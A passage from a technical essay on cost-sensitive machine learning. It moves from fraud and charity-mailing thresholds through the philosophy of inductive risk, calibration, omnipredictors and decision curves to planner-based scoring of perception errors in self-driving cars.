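A single table gives every miss the same cost. In many applications the sum at stake differs from one case to the next, and the record shows it. Elkan's example is a credit card transaction of x dollars. Approving it costs x if it is fraudulent and earns 0.02x if it is legitimate. Refusing it earns 20 dollars if it is fraudulent, since that may prevent further fraud, and costs 20 dollars if it is legitimate, since that annoys the customer. The same algebra as before gives the probability of fraud above which the bank should refuse:

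(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The bank should refuse a 20-dollar purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 34%. The threshold falls to about 15% for 100 dollars and 4% for 1,000 dollars, so the bank should refuse some large purchases that are very probably honest.

Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, applied this idea to a charity's mailing list. A letter costs $0.68, so the charity should write to a past donor if the probability of a gift times its expected size is more than $0.68. For an expected gift of $5, the probability must be above 13.6%, and for $50, above 1.4%. Because only about 5% of the people on the list gave, a standard decision tree pruned for accuracy shrank to a single rule predicting that nobody gives. That rule was about 95% accurate, but the charity would have raised no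 money by following it.

Even here, someone has to estimate the cost. The charity doesn't know what a person will give until the gift arrives, and it has amounts only for people who gave, who may differ from the rest. In *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, also from 2001, the same two researchers corrected for this with a method from econometrics. Fraud detection is simpler because each transfer record includes the amount. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner and colleagues (2020) put each transfer's costs into the training objective and derived a separate threshold for each one.

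*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) points out that two classifiers with the same number of misses and false alarms can have different total costs when the cost of an error differs from case to case. Systems A and B in the first section are an example.

Fraud detection and charity mailing suit the method unusually well for three reasons, none of which applies to a car or a school. The harm is money, the record contains the amount or a good basis for estimating it, and a given prediction always leads to the same action, such as sending a letter or refusing a transaction.

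### What the costs leave out

The table has no entry for context that is missing from the data. One reply is to add the context, either as an input to the model or as a factor in each example's weight in the training loss. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, did both for a simulated robot crossing a room full of obstacles. The model had to predict failures about five seconds ahead. In the fixed weighting scheme, a near miss had five times the weight of straying from the route. In the adaptive scheme, the weight also rose with the robot's speed, its closeness to obstacles and the uncertainty of its sensors.

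| Training of a simple linear model | Near misses predicted | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes, no costs | 85.1% | 14.3% |
| Fixed costs | 98.5% | 33.3% |
| Costs that depend on context | 99.8% | 49.9% |

Most of the last improvement came from raising more alarms. When Ferzana set both cost-sensitive models to a false-alarm rate of about 33%, the one with context predicted 98.6% of near misses and the other 98.4%. XGBoost, a more flexible model, predicted 99.8% without any severity costs. Of its alarms, 98% were correct, compared with 69% for the linear model with fixed costs. This fits Dmochowski and colleagues' theory that costs help most when the model is too simple for the task. In Ferzana's model, context affected only the cost of failures, so a false alarm counted the same whether the robot would slow down or stop completely.

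A broader test had a similar result. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) gave each example its own error cost, based on how clear-cut the case was. For online comments, the cost rose with agreement among the people who had labelled the comment toxic or harmless. The costs changed the evaluation considerably. A model that misclassified 5.3% of comments incurred only 1.8% of the possible cost, because most of its errors were on comments that people also disagreed about. Using the costs in training made little difference overall. Weighting examples by cost reduced the cost of errors by 14.5% on photographs of injured turkeys, raised it by 6.6% on photographs of plants and hardly changed it on comments or blood-pressure data. None of the other methods they tried, including resampling and moving the threshold, helped consistently. The clearest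 gain, 20%, was on artificial data whose costs depended almost entirely on the inputs.

Kang and Mussmann suggest that costs help in training to the extent that the inputs predict them. Their costs measure ambiguity rather than harm, but the same should hold for harm, because the best decision for a given input depends only on the average cost of a miss and of a false alarm among all cases with that input. If the input contains no information about how those cases differ, giving each case its own cost can't change the decision. At Kenwood High School, for example, no input to the classifier could have shown whether the principal would later notice the cancellation.

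Cost-sensitive training also adds up errors as if each caused harm independently. Suppose ten gunmen each appear in 50 camera images. Detector A finds each gun in the first image and misses it in the other 49. Detector B finds two of the guns in every image and never finds the other eight. If the cost table assigns 1,000 to each miss, A's 490 misses total 490,000 and B's 400 total 400,000, so B scores better. Yet A raises an alert for all ten gunmen and B for only two. False alarms also interact. A low threshold that is right for one alert considered alone may produce so many false alarms that guards stop looking closely, which makes every later error more harmful.

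An engineer can address the first problem by scoring each gunman instead of each image. The second is harder because today's decision changes the costs of tomorrow's. It arises even in charity mailing, where this month's letter may affect next month's gift. Pednault, Abe and Zadrozny (2002) used reinforcement learning, which learns a rule for a whole sequence of decisions, and tested it on about two years of monthly promotions from the charity data. Such a method needs a record or a simulation of how each action changes what happens next. It also drops the cost matrix's simplifying assumption that each kind of error has a fixed cost.

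Finally, the cost weights in the loss are fixed when the model is trained, but the costs themselves can change later. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) uses the term cost drift for cases where the costs of decisions change after deployment while the data stay the same. If Baltimore County stopped sending alerts to principals, a false alarm would probably do less harm, though the cameras would record the same scenes. The usual response is to reset the decision threshold, which takes no retraining. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the documentation of the widely used software library scikit-learn, shows how to do this and warns that the default threshold of 0.5 is most likely not optimal.

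Resetting the threshold works if someone notices that the costs have changed and the model's probabilities are accurate. It works less well for a model too simple to represent those probabilities, which may need retraining for each new cost ratio. If the engineers weighted the training loss by the old costs, they must first undo that weighting, or the costs will count twice. It is easier to leave costs out of training, so that the model outputs a plain probability and whoever knows the current response to an alert sets the threshold.

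## The view that the model should report probabilities and its user should weigh the costs

Philosophers of science argued about the same division of labour in the 1950s, with a scientist in the place of the model. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that ethical judgments are part of scientific work because scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

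Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted the reasoning but rejected the premise that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A physician wants to give it to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability may be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for everyone will mislead one of them. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less serious use. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each decide. The gun detector in the previous section is similar, since a 1% probability justified sending a guard but not armed police.

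Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which can also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against the view and admitted that the view's difficulties might be fatal. For a learned component, somebody has to decide that the model's probabilities are accurate enough to release. If the detector reports 5% for images that show a gun 15% of the time, a school that sends armed police will ignore those images, at an average cost of 150 units each, compared with 85 for an alert. How much testing is needed to rule out such an error depends on the costs, as Rudner said. Still, this is a much smaller judgment than choosing a threshold for every user. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy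 advisor makes value judgments*, agreed that critics had found faults in Rudner's argument but defended its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

Scientists also make judgments about error before they have any probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats for two years. Pathologists examined slides of the female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and each time they counted a different number of tumours on the same slides. In 1990, seven pathologists settled disagreements by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their count. Calling every borderline growth benign makes dioxin look safer than it may be, which can harm the public, while calling them all malignant may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists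 wouldn't have removed the problem, because liver damage on the slides revealed which rats had received the two higher doses. Douglas argues against Jeffrey that the officials who later use such results never see these choices and so can't weigh them.

Training labels involve the same kind of choice. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 scans, of which experts would call ten cancerous, ten borderline and eighty healthy. It should report a 10% probability of cancer for each scan if the labels count borderline scans as healthy, and 20% if they count them as cancer. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 15% would treat these patients only in the second case. The people who label the scans could record "borderline" as a separate class and let the doctor decide how to count it, as Jeffrey wanted, but they can do this only for the ambiguities they notice.

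### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Jeffrey's proposal requires a calibrated model, meaning that for each probability v, the event occurs in a share v of the inputs to which the model gives that probability. Users of such a model can apply the threshold formula from the previous section, and no other rule that uses only the reported probability will have a lower average cost. They can also calculate that average cost in advance.

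A calibrated model may still be useless. If 1% of images show a gun, a model that reports 1% for every image is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the images that do. A model can also rank cases well but report the wrong probabilities. A common measure called AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) point out in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that dividing every reported risk by ten leaves the AUC unchanged. But a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would then hear that his risk was 4%, and he would probably decline a biopsy.

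Proper scoring rules penalize both failures. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Two examples are the log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

These scores are directly related to costs, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this connection to work from the 1960s. Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, so that a user acts when the probability is at least c. Suppose the model reports 0.3 and the event doesn't happen. Users with c below 0.3 raise a false alarm at a cost of c, and the others have no cost. If the values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost is 0.3²/2 = 0.045, which is half the Brier score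 of 0.09. If the event does happen, users with c above 0.3 miss it, and the average cost is 0.7²/2 = 0.245, again half the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore twice the average cost over users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The log loss is also a weighted sum over thresholds, but it gives more weight to users for whom one error is far worse than the other.

A proper scoring rule thus contains an assumption about how common each cost ratio is among users. An even spread is often unrealistic. In the gun example, the thresholds ranged from about 0.001 for guards to 0.09 for police, and that range makes up only 9% of the Brier score's average. Flores and colleagues derived versions of both scores that average only over a chosen range. They tested them on models of breast cancer risk, because guidelines disagree on whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen from a risk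 of 1.66% or 3%. A model trained with an internal threshold of 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. When the score was averaged only between 1.66% and 3%, that model did about 18% better than the others. This is some evidence against leaving costs out of training altogether, since the model trained with a rough idea of these doctors' threshold suited them best.

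### Guarantees for many users at once

Calibration becomes harder with more than two classes. A model for skin conditions may report a probability for each of seven diagnoses. Full calibration requires that, among patients who receive the same seven probabilities, each diagnosis occurs at the rate reported for it. The number of possible predictions can grow exponentially with the number of classes, and so can the amount of data needed to check calibration.

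Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker condition that covers only errors that could affect a decision. Each user has a loss that depends on the true class and the action, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss according to the model. The model has decision calibration for K actions if the average loss calculated from its predictions equals the actual average loss, for every loss with K actions and every decision rule that would be best for some such loss. With decision calibration, a user can't lower their average loss by switching to a rule meant for another user's loss. They also know their average loss in advance, which is useful to a hospital that never learns what happened to many of its patients.

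The main theorem concerns an approximate version with a tolerance ε, for which the number of examples needed to check and correct a model grows only polynomially with the number of classes, the number of actions and 1/ε. The algorithm looks for the division of the predictions into K groups that makes the average prediction differ most from the average outcome. It shifts the predictions in each group by that difference and repeats the search until no large difference remains. The correction doesn't noticeably increase the model's squared error.

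Zhao and colleagues tested this on a skin-lesion classifier with about 90% accuracy. Under one plausible loss function for treating or not treating a patient, the actual loss was generally much greater than the classifier's predictions implied, but the two nearly matched after the correction. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, the correction also narrowed the gap but improved the decisions only slightly, so the hospital would have gained mainly a better estimate of its losses.

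The theorem covers averages over a population, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can't use it to promise anything to an individual patient. It also assumes that the loss doesn't depend directly on the input, so it doesn't cover harm that rises with a car's speed if speed is one of the inputs. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, although it needs few examples. In experiments, Zhao and colleagues replaced the exact search with one that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, can perform.

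Decision calibration doesn't ensure that a model is any good, because a model that always reports the average frequencies also satisfies it. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) offers a stronger guarantee. Engineers choose a class of losses and a class of comparison rules, such as all straight-line classifiers. An omnipredictor is a single model whose output a user can adjust to any loss in the class without looking at the data again. The adjusted output has an average loss at most slightly above that of the best comparison rule for that loss. The paper gives a medical example, in which one prediction of an infection may be used to decide both whether somebody can go for a walk and whether they can work in a nursing home.

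The strongest argument for putting costs into training is that adjusting a threshold afterwards may not be enough. Dmochowski and colleagues showed that the best straight line for separating the classes can turn as the cost ratio changes, while moving a threshold can only shift it. Gopalan and colleagues give a similar example and note that recalibrating the line doesn't help either. An omnipredictor avoids the problem because it doesn't have to be a straight line, and it does about as well as the best line for each cost ratio.

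Their way of building one relies on multicalibration, a condition from research on fairness that requires a model to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. In their version, among inputs that receive the same prediction, the output of a comparison rule must have almost no correlation with the label. The proof considers the inputs that all receive a prediction p:

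1. A comparison rule may choose different actions for these inputs. Replace its actions on the positive cases by their average, and do the same for the negative cases. If the loss is convex, which means that an average action never costs more than the average of the costs, this can't increase the rule's loss.
2. Because the rule's output has almost no correlation with the label, the two averages are nearly equal. The rule therefore does hardly better than one fixed action for the whole group.
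3. The best fixed action for a group in which a share p of the cases are positive is the one the user would choose on reading the prediction p.

The theorem applies only to convex losses that don't change too abruptly with the action. These include fixed costs for misses and false alarms, but exclude some physical harms. For example, the speed at which a braking car hits a pedestrian isn't convex in the braking force, because each extra unit of braking removes more speed than the last. The theorem also requires a learning algorithm that can beat random guessing whenever some comparison rule predicts the labels reasonably well. The guarantee is relative to the comparison rules, so if every straight line does badly, an omnipredictor for straight lines may do badly too.

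Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) reports a proof that covers non-convex losses and extends omniprediction to losses that depend on information about individuals. The loss can then account for part of the context, provided the data include it.

A more important limitation for safety is that the permitted error grows with the largest possible loss. Decision calibration allows a gap of ε times the largest loss, and *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) defines omnipredictors for losses between 0 and 1 with an added error of ε. If the loss from missing a gun is 1,000 units and ε is 0.01, either guarantee allows an error of about 10 units per image. When 1% of images show a gun, a school that never raises an alert also loses an average of 10 units per image, so a guarantee with that tolerance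 would be almost useless to the school.

### Decision curves and current practice

Medical researchers have a simpler way to separate a model's quality from its users' costs. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed calculating a model's net benefit at each decision threshold t that a doctor might reasonably use. For n patients, of whom the model correctly flags TP and wrongly flags FP,

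net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

If a user acts whenever the predicted probability is at least t, each false positive counts as t/(1 − t) of a true positive. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk of cancer is at least 10% treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so nine unnecessary biopsies offset the benefit of finding one cancer.

Vickers and colleagues use an invented group of men with raised results on a blood test, 10% of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. A second test detects 40% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Among 100 men, it finds four cancers and leads to nine unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 4 − 9/9 = 3 per 100 men, the same as finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. The same calculation works for other thresholds.

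| Threshold | Net benefit of using the test, per 100 men | Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone, per 100 men |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | −12.5 |

Doing no biopsies always has a net benefit of zero. A doctor with a threshold of 5% should therefore skip the test and biopsy everyone, while one with a threshold of 10% or 20% should use the test. A decision curve plots these values for all reasonable thresholds, so Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian could each find their own answer on the same graph. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues stress in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) that the method needs no separate data on costs.

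The user weighs the harms by choosing a threshold, the predicted risk above which to act. The right threshold depends on what happens after the prediction. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. It is worth taking only if a patient's risk is above 10%, because at that risk it prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients. If a better drug with the same side effect lowers the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%, though the model and its predictions haven't changed.

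By 2019, more than 1,000 publications had cited the original paper, and editorials in leading medical journals had recommended the method. Machine learning researchers mostly evaluate classifiers in other ways. Flores and colleagues used a language model to find the measures reported in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and checked a few of its answers by hand. Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a conference on health, 78.8% reported AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules.

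Accuracy is the right measure only if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. AUC can be read as an average over possible ratios between the two harms, but the weights come from the model's own scores, not from how much harm the errors do to anyone. A reader for whom one error is worse than the other therefore can't tell from either measure which model to choose. The survey covers research papers, and companies may test their products differently. Many researchers also train with the log loss, so their models may produce usable probabilities even if the published results don't show how good those probabilities are.

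### Detectors, rare cases and repeated decisions

A prostate biopsy suits this view well, because the prediction concerns one event and the doctor makes one decision about it. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a score. Once engineers have decided how closely a box must fit an object to count as a match, they can calibrate the scores so that 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 match a real object. But if the detector returns no box for a pedestrian, the car has no score to compare with a threshold, however low.

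In principle, the model could solve this by reporting a probability for every possible scene. But if 20 places in view may each contain a pedestrian, there are more than a million combinations, too many for the model to be fully calibrated on. A sensible alternative is to report the probability of one important event, such as something entering the car's lane within two seconds. However, whoever chooses the event must already know what the car will do with that probability, so the model no longer has the neutrality between users that Jeffrey intended.

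A model can also be calibrated overall but give wrong probabilities in rare situations. Suppose a gun detector reports 1% for 10,000 images, and 100 of them do show a gun, so it is calibrated at that value. Of these images, 9,900 were taken in daytime and contain 50 of the guns, while the other 100 were taken at night and contain the other 50. A school that responds to alerts by sending armed police has a threshold of 9%, so it ignores all the images. Ignoring the night images causes 50,000 units of harm, whereas alerts for all 100 would have caused 5,000.

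Multicalibration would reveal this error if night-time images were among the groups it covers. Each group must be identifiable from the model's input and have enough data. The threshold for sending a guard is roughly a one in 1,000 chance of a gun. To show with 95% confidence that guns appear in a smaller share of a group's images, engineers would need about 3,000 images from that group, none of them containing a gun. They would need another 3,000 for every other group, and the rarest situations have the fewest images.

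Many systems don't pass on a probability. If a vendor sets the threshold at 0.1% because it expects guards to respond, a school that sends police receives the same alert for a probability of 0.2% as for one of 50%. The vendor has then accepted the hypothesis on everyone's behalf, which Jeffrey said scientists shouldn't do. The school can review the images, but it can't recover the probability. Passing on a score helps only if the score is calibrated. If the Kenwood students' allegations about the software are true and other alerts had scores similar to the alleged 90%, a user who treated that figure as the true probability would have been badly wrong.

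Finally, the guarantees apply to each decision separately. If guards have time to check only 20 images a day, the decision to send them an image depends on what the other images show, so the school needs a good ranking more than a fixed threshold. In a car, the errors may be linked. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of images and the misses are independent, it will miss her in five given images in a row about once in ten billion times. If the misses have a lasting cause, such as glare or an unusual posture, it may miss her in all five once in a hundred times. The probabilities for single images can be calibrated in either case. In the earlier example, five more missed images were enough for a car travelling at 50 km/h to hit the pedestrian instead of stopping in time.

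## The view that perception should be scored by its effect on the planner

A company that builds a self-driving car knows that the car's own planner will use the detector's output, so it doesn't need a score that suits every possible user. Its engineers can run the planner on a recorded scene twice, once with the objects the detector found and once with the correct labels. The detector's mistakes made a difference in that scene if the car would brake in one run and drive on in the other, but not if it would drive on in both.

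Comparing runs also works when the detector misses a pedestrian. A missed pedestrian has no score to compare with a threshold, but engineers can still compare the planner's output with and without her.

The usual alternatives to planner-based scoring either ignore context or weight errors by hand. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that standard detection scores penalize missing a distant parked car as much as missing a car that brakes hard just ahead. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, ask how to compare a speed error of 5 m/s with a size estimate that is 25% too large. They cite a metric that weights each error by the inverse cube of the object's distance from the self-driving car, whether the object is in front or behind.

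### Comparing two plans

Philion and colleagues propose a score called the planning KL-divergence, or PKL. It needs a planner that outputs probabilities, so they trained a neural network to predict where a car will go. The network takes a map and the objects detected over the last two seconds. For each quarter of a second over about the next four seconds, it gives the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of a grid. They trained it on 1.2 million trajectories from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore.

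Let p(x) be the probability of square x when the network receives the correct labels, and q(x) the probability when it receives the detections. The PKL is

Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)],

summed over all squares and time steps. It is zero for perfect detections and grows as the two plans diverge.

Suppose the car can only drive on or stop, and that with correct labels the planner gives driving on a 90% probability and stopping 10%. If missing a distant parked car changes these to 89% and 11%, the divergence is about 0.0005. If a phantom car just ahead changes them to 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76, more than 3,000 times as large. This ratio comes from the planner's probabilities rather than from weights chosen by hand.

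Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from recorded scenes. The nuScenes detection score, a hand-designed mix of several kinds of error, stayed about the same whichever vehicles they removed. PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were closer or faster. The researchers also showed paid online workers pairs of faulty detections that the two scores ranked in opposite orders, and 79% of 730 responses matched PKL's ranking of which was more dangerous. Some workers' comments suggested they hadn't understood the task, so this is modest evidence, and it concerns people's opinions rather than crashes.

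Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection contest. The PKL ranking closely matched the ranking by mean average precision, the standard detection score, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Among the best entries the correlation was only 0.47, so the choice of score matters most to a company choosing between good detectors.

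### Weighting errors by the plan's sensitivity

PKL relies on a particular neural planner. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) object in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* that when the score gets worse, engineers can't tell whether the detector or the planner is at fault. They add that most real vehicles use other kinds of planner.

Their own method uses only a cost function, which measures how undesirable a situation is. Many different planners could minimize the same function. The function is a weighted sum of terms for leaving the lane, steering or accelerating hard, failing to make progress and coming close to other road users. They chose the terms but estimated the weights from recordings of human drivers, assuming that people drive in ways that keep the cost low. They weight errors about another road user by the size of the function's gradient, which is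 how quickly the cost changes as that road user's position changes.

In a simulated head-on encounter, two predictions of the other vehicle's path were wrong by the same distance. The prediction that veered into the car's path had a sensitivity of 0.90, and the one that veered away had 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the true path. Each error's weight was 1 plus any excess over the true path's sensitivity, so the first error had a weight of 1.33 and the second 1. In real recordings, the closest road users usually had little influence on the plan, often because they were pedestrians on the sidewalk. This is a good argument against weighting errors only by how close the road user is.

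But a gradient describes only small changes. Li and Yang give an example in which the cost of being near an object is 1 divided by its distance in metres. If an object is 1 metre away and the detector places it at 0.9 metres, the cost changes by 0.11. If it is 2 metres away and the detector places it at 2.5 metres, the cost changes by 0.10. Multiplying each error by the gradient gives 0.10 and 0.125, which wrongly ranks the second error as worse.

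### Errors that bear on the choice and errors that don't

Li and Yang avoid this problem by comparing whole actions. Their planner gives every action a utility in every possible state of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Let p(s) be the true distribution of states and q(s) the one that perception reports, so that the perception error is e(s) = q(s) − p(s). Let D(s) be the advantage, in state s, of the action that is best given the truth over some alternative. The error then changes the planner's margin in favour of the best action by

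∫ e(s) D(s) ds.

This integral is an inner product, which extends the dot product of two arrows to functions. Like an arrow, e can be split into a part along the direction of D and a part at right angles to it. The first part, which is proportional to D, is the planning-critical error, and it changes the comparison between the two actions. The other part is the planning-invariant error, whose inner product with D is zero, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

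Li and Yang illustrate the split with a car 2 metres wide in the middle of a road 6 metres wide. The car's path runs from −1 to 1 metres, measured across the road from its centre. A cone lies somewhere between −3 and −2, with every position equally likely, but perception places it between −1 and 0. Driving on carries a penalty of 10 if the cone is in the path and 0 otherwise. Braking hard always carries a penalty of 5.

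1. Given the truth, driving on costs 0 and braking costs 5, so driving on is better by a margin of 5.
2. Given what perception reports, driving on costs 10, so the car brakes. The margin in favour of driving on has fallen by 10, from 5 to −5.
3. The error e is −1 between −3 and −2, 1 between −1 and 0, and 0 elsewhere. Its square, added up across the road, is 2.
4. The advantage D of driving on is −5 inside the path and 5 outside it. Its square adds up to 25 × 6 = 150.
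5. The inner product of e and D is −5 − 5 = −10, the change found in step 2. The part of e proportional to D is (−10/150)D, which is 1/3 inside the path and −1/3 outside it. Its square adds up to 6 × 1/9 = 2/3.

One third of the squared error therefore affects the choice. Subtracting this part from e leaves a remainder that adds up to 1/3 inside the path and 1/3 outside it, so the remainder raises the calculated cost of driving on by 10 × 1/3 and that of braking by 5 × 2/3. Both increases equal 10/3, so the remainder doesn't affect the comparison. The car brakes needlessly, at a cost of 5.

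The same calculation works for other mistakes about the same cone.

| Perceived position | Distance from the true position | Share of squared error that is critical | Fall in the margin | Action | Needless cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 to −0.6 | 1.4 m | 5% | 4 | Drives on | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 2 m | 33% | 10 | Brakes | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 5 m | 0% | 0 | Drives on | 0 |

The largest position error is harmless, because it moves the cone from one side of the road to the other. The critical share doesn't measure harm either, because on a road twice as wide, the second error's share would be a sixth, but the car would still brake. Li and Yang's score instead uses the largest fall in the margin across all the alternatives the planner considered.

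In the first row, the margin falls by 4 but the car still does what it should, so the error causes no harm. Li and Yang's score counts such errors, so it measures near misses along with harm. This is useful for finding weaknesses in a detector, since a slightly larger error would have made the car brake. But a detector can also get a worse score without making the car drive any worse.

### Small changes of path with serious consequences

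Li and Yang's main objection to PKL is that the size of a change in the car's path doesn't determine how dangerous the change is. In one of their examples, the car makes a wide but harmless detour around a cone that isn't there. In another, it moves only slightly to the right but hits a real cone.

They found a similar case in recordings from their own test cars. A test car was moving slowly behind another vehicle and braking gently when the detector reported a phantom vehicle directly in front. The planner braked so hard that a car close behind might not have stopped in time. Because the test car was already slow, its planned path hardly changed, and the PKL was only 0.8. But its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose from about 0.7 to 76 m/s³, when the usual limit is around 1.

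PKL can also be too high. If the correct plan gives an unlikely movement a small probability and the other plan gives it almost none, the logarithm in the formula can become very large. Li and Yang show scenes in which the car should stay where it is with or without the errors, yet PKL is still high.

They asked ten drivers to compare 258 pairs of scenes that different scores ranked in opposite orders. The drivers preferred their score to PKL in 61% of cases and to the nuScenes detection score in 82%. The advantage over PKL is fairly small. Neither this survey nor the one by Philion and colleagues tests whether a score predicts how well a car drives.

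### Estimating the risk while the car is driving

All these scores need correct labels, which a car on the road doesn't have. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses guesses instead. When a separate monitor detects a perception failure, for instance because the radar picks up an obstacle that the camera misses, software generates plausible versions of the real scene, such as one with the missing obstacle added.

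The method next predicts how other road users may move in the perceived scene and in the plausible ones, and calculates a cost for each prediction from distance and relative speed. It sets a threshold that the cost rarely exceeds in the perceived scene, then estimates the probability that the cost exceeds this threshold in the plausible scenes, given that it doesn't in the perceived one. The car can sample costs from each scene separately but can't observe how they vary together, so Antonante and colleagues derived bounds on this probability that hold however the costs are related. The alarm sounds only if the lower bound is high enough, a level set at 90% in their tests.

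Comparing scenes, unlike simply measuring danger, shows how much of the danger comes from a perception error. Suppose a car cuts in ahead, and perception locates it correctly but slightly underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist. The situation is dangerous, but this error adds almost nothing to the danger, so the alarm doesn't sound.

Antonante and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated scenes with deliberate failures, such as missed vehicles, phantom obstacles and wrong speeds. The simulated car collided in 24 of them. With the best settings, the method gave an alarm in 22 of those 24 scenes and in 5 of the other 76. A method that considers whether other road users could steer into a collision gave an alarm in 23 of the 24, but also in about 71 of the other 76. The new method's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false alarms, was 0.86, compared with 0.43 for the better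 of two existing methods. Its alarm came an average of 4.7 seconds before the collision, which is enough time for most cars to stop in a city.

These figures are probably better than the method would achieve on the road. Antonante and colleagues assumed that a monitor had already found each failure, and they made the plausible scenes by adding a little noise to the correct answer. The test therefore shows that a car could estimate how much a failure matters if it had a rough estimate of what it had missed.

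*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the planner to decide where a car should look more closely. The software first examines the whole image at low resolution and plans an action. It then inserts imaginary objects at many positions and checks where one would change that action. A high-resolution detector examines only those regions and the objects on which the current action depends, and the process repeats until the action stops changing. On three driving datasets, the method chose the same action as full high-resolution detection in about 98% of images and used about a quarter of the pixels.

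They also proved that the match is exact for a planner that brakes according to the most urgent object and for one that chooses among fixed paths by the worst object on each. The proof assumes that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole image, which is only roughly true. The 98% also doesn't measure severity, since a wrong action counts the same on an empty road as in front of a pedestrian.

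### Training a model on the cost of its decisions

Engineers can use the same comparison to train a model as well as to test it. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* defines a loss as the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one. This loss would be 5 for the misplaced cone and 0 for the other two mistakes in the table. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026), an extension, calls this loss decision regret.

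Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate such training with an example of two roads. A model must predict each road's cost from a single measurement with a straight line, although the true costs follow curves. Ordinary least squares produces lines that fit the 20 data points closely but cross in the wrong place, so the model chooses the wrong road for a range of measurements. Training on decisions produces lines that lie far from the data but cross in the right place, so all 20 choices are correct. Those lines would badly mislead anyone who used them to estimate the roads' costs, much as a probability from a cost-weighted model would mislead a user.

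This loss jumps whenever the decision changes, so ordinary training methods can't minimize it directly. Elmachtoub and Grigas instead minimize a smoother function that is never below it. They proved that if the data's distribution is fully known and the costs are continuous and symmetric around their average, minimizing either function gives the same predictions.

Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, calculate how slight changes in a model's parameters change the decision that is best according to the model. They then adjust the parameters to improve that decision's outcome. Their motivating example is a car, for which mistaking a pedestrian for a tree matters far more than mistaking a garbage can for a tree.

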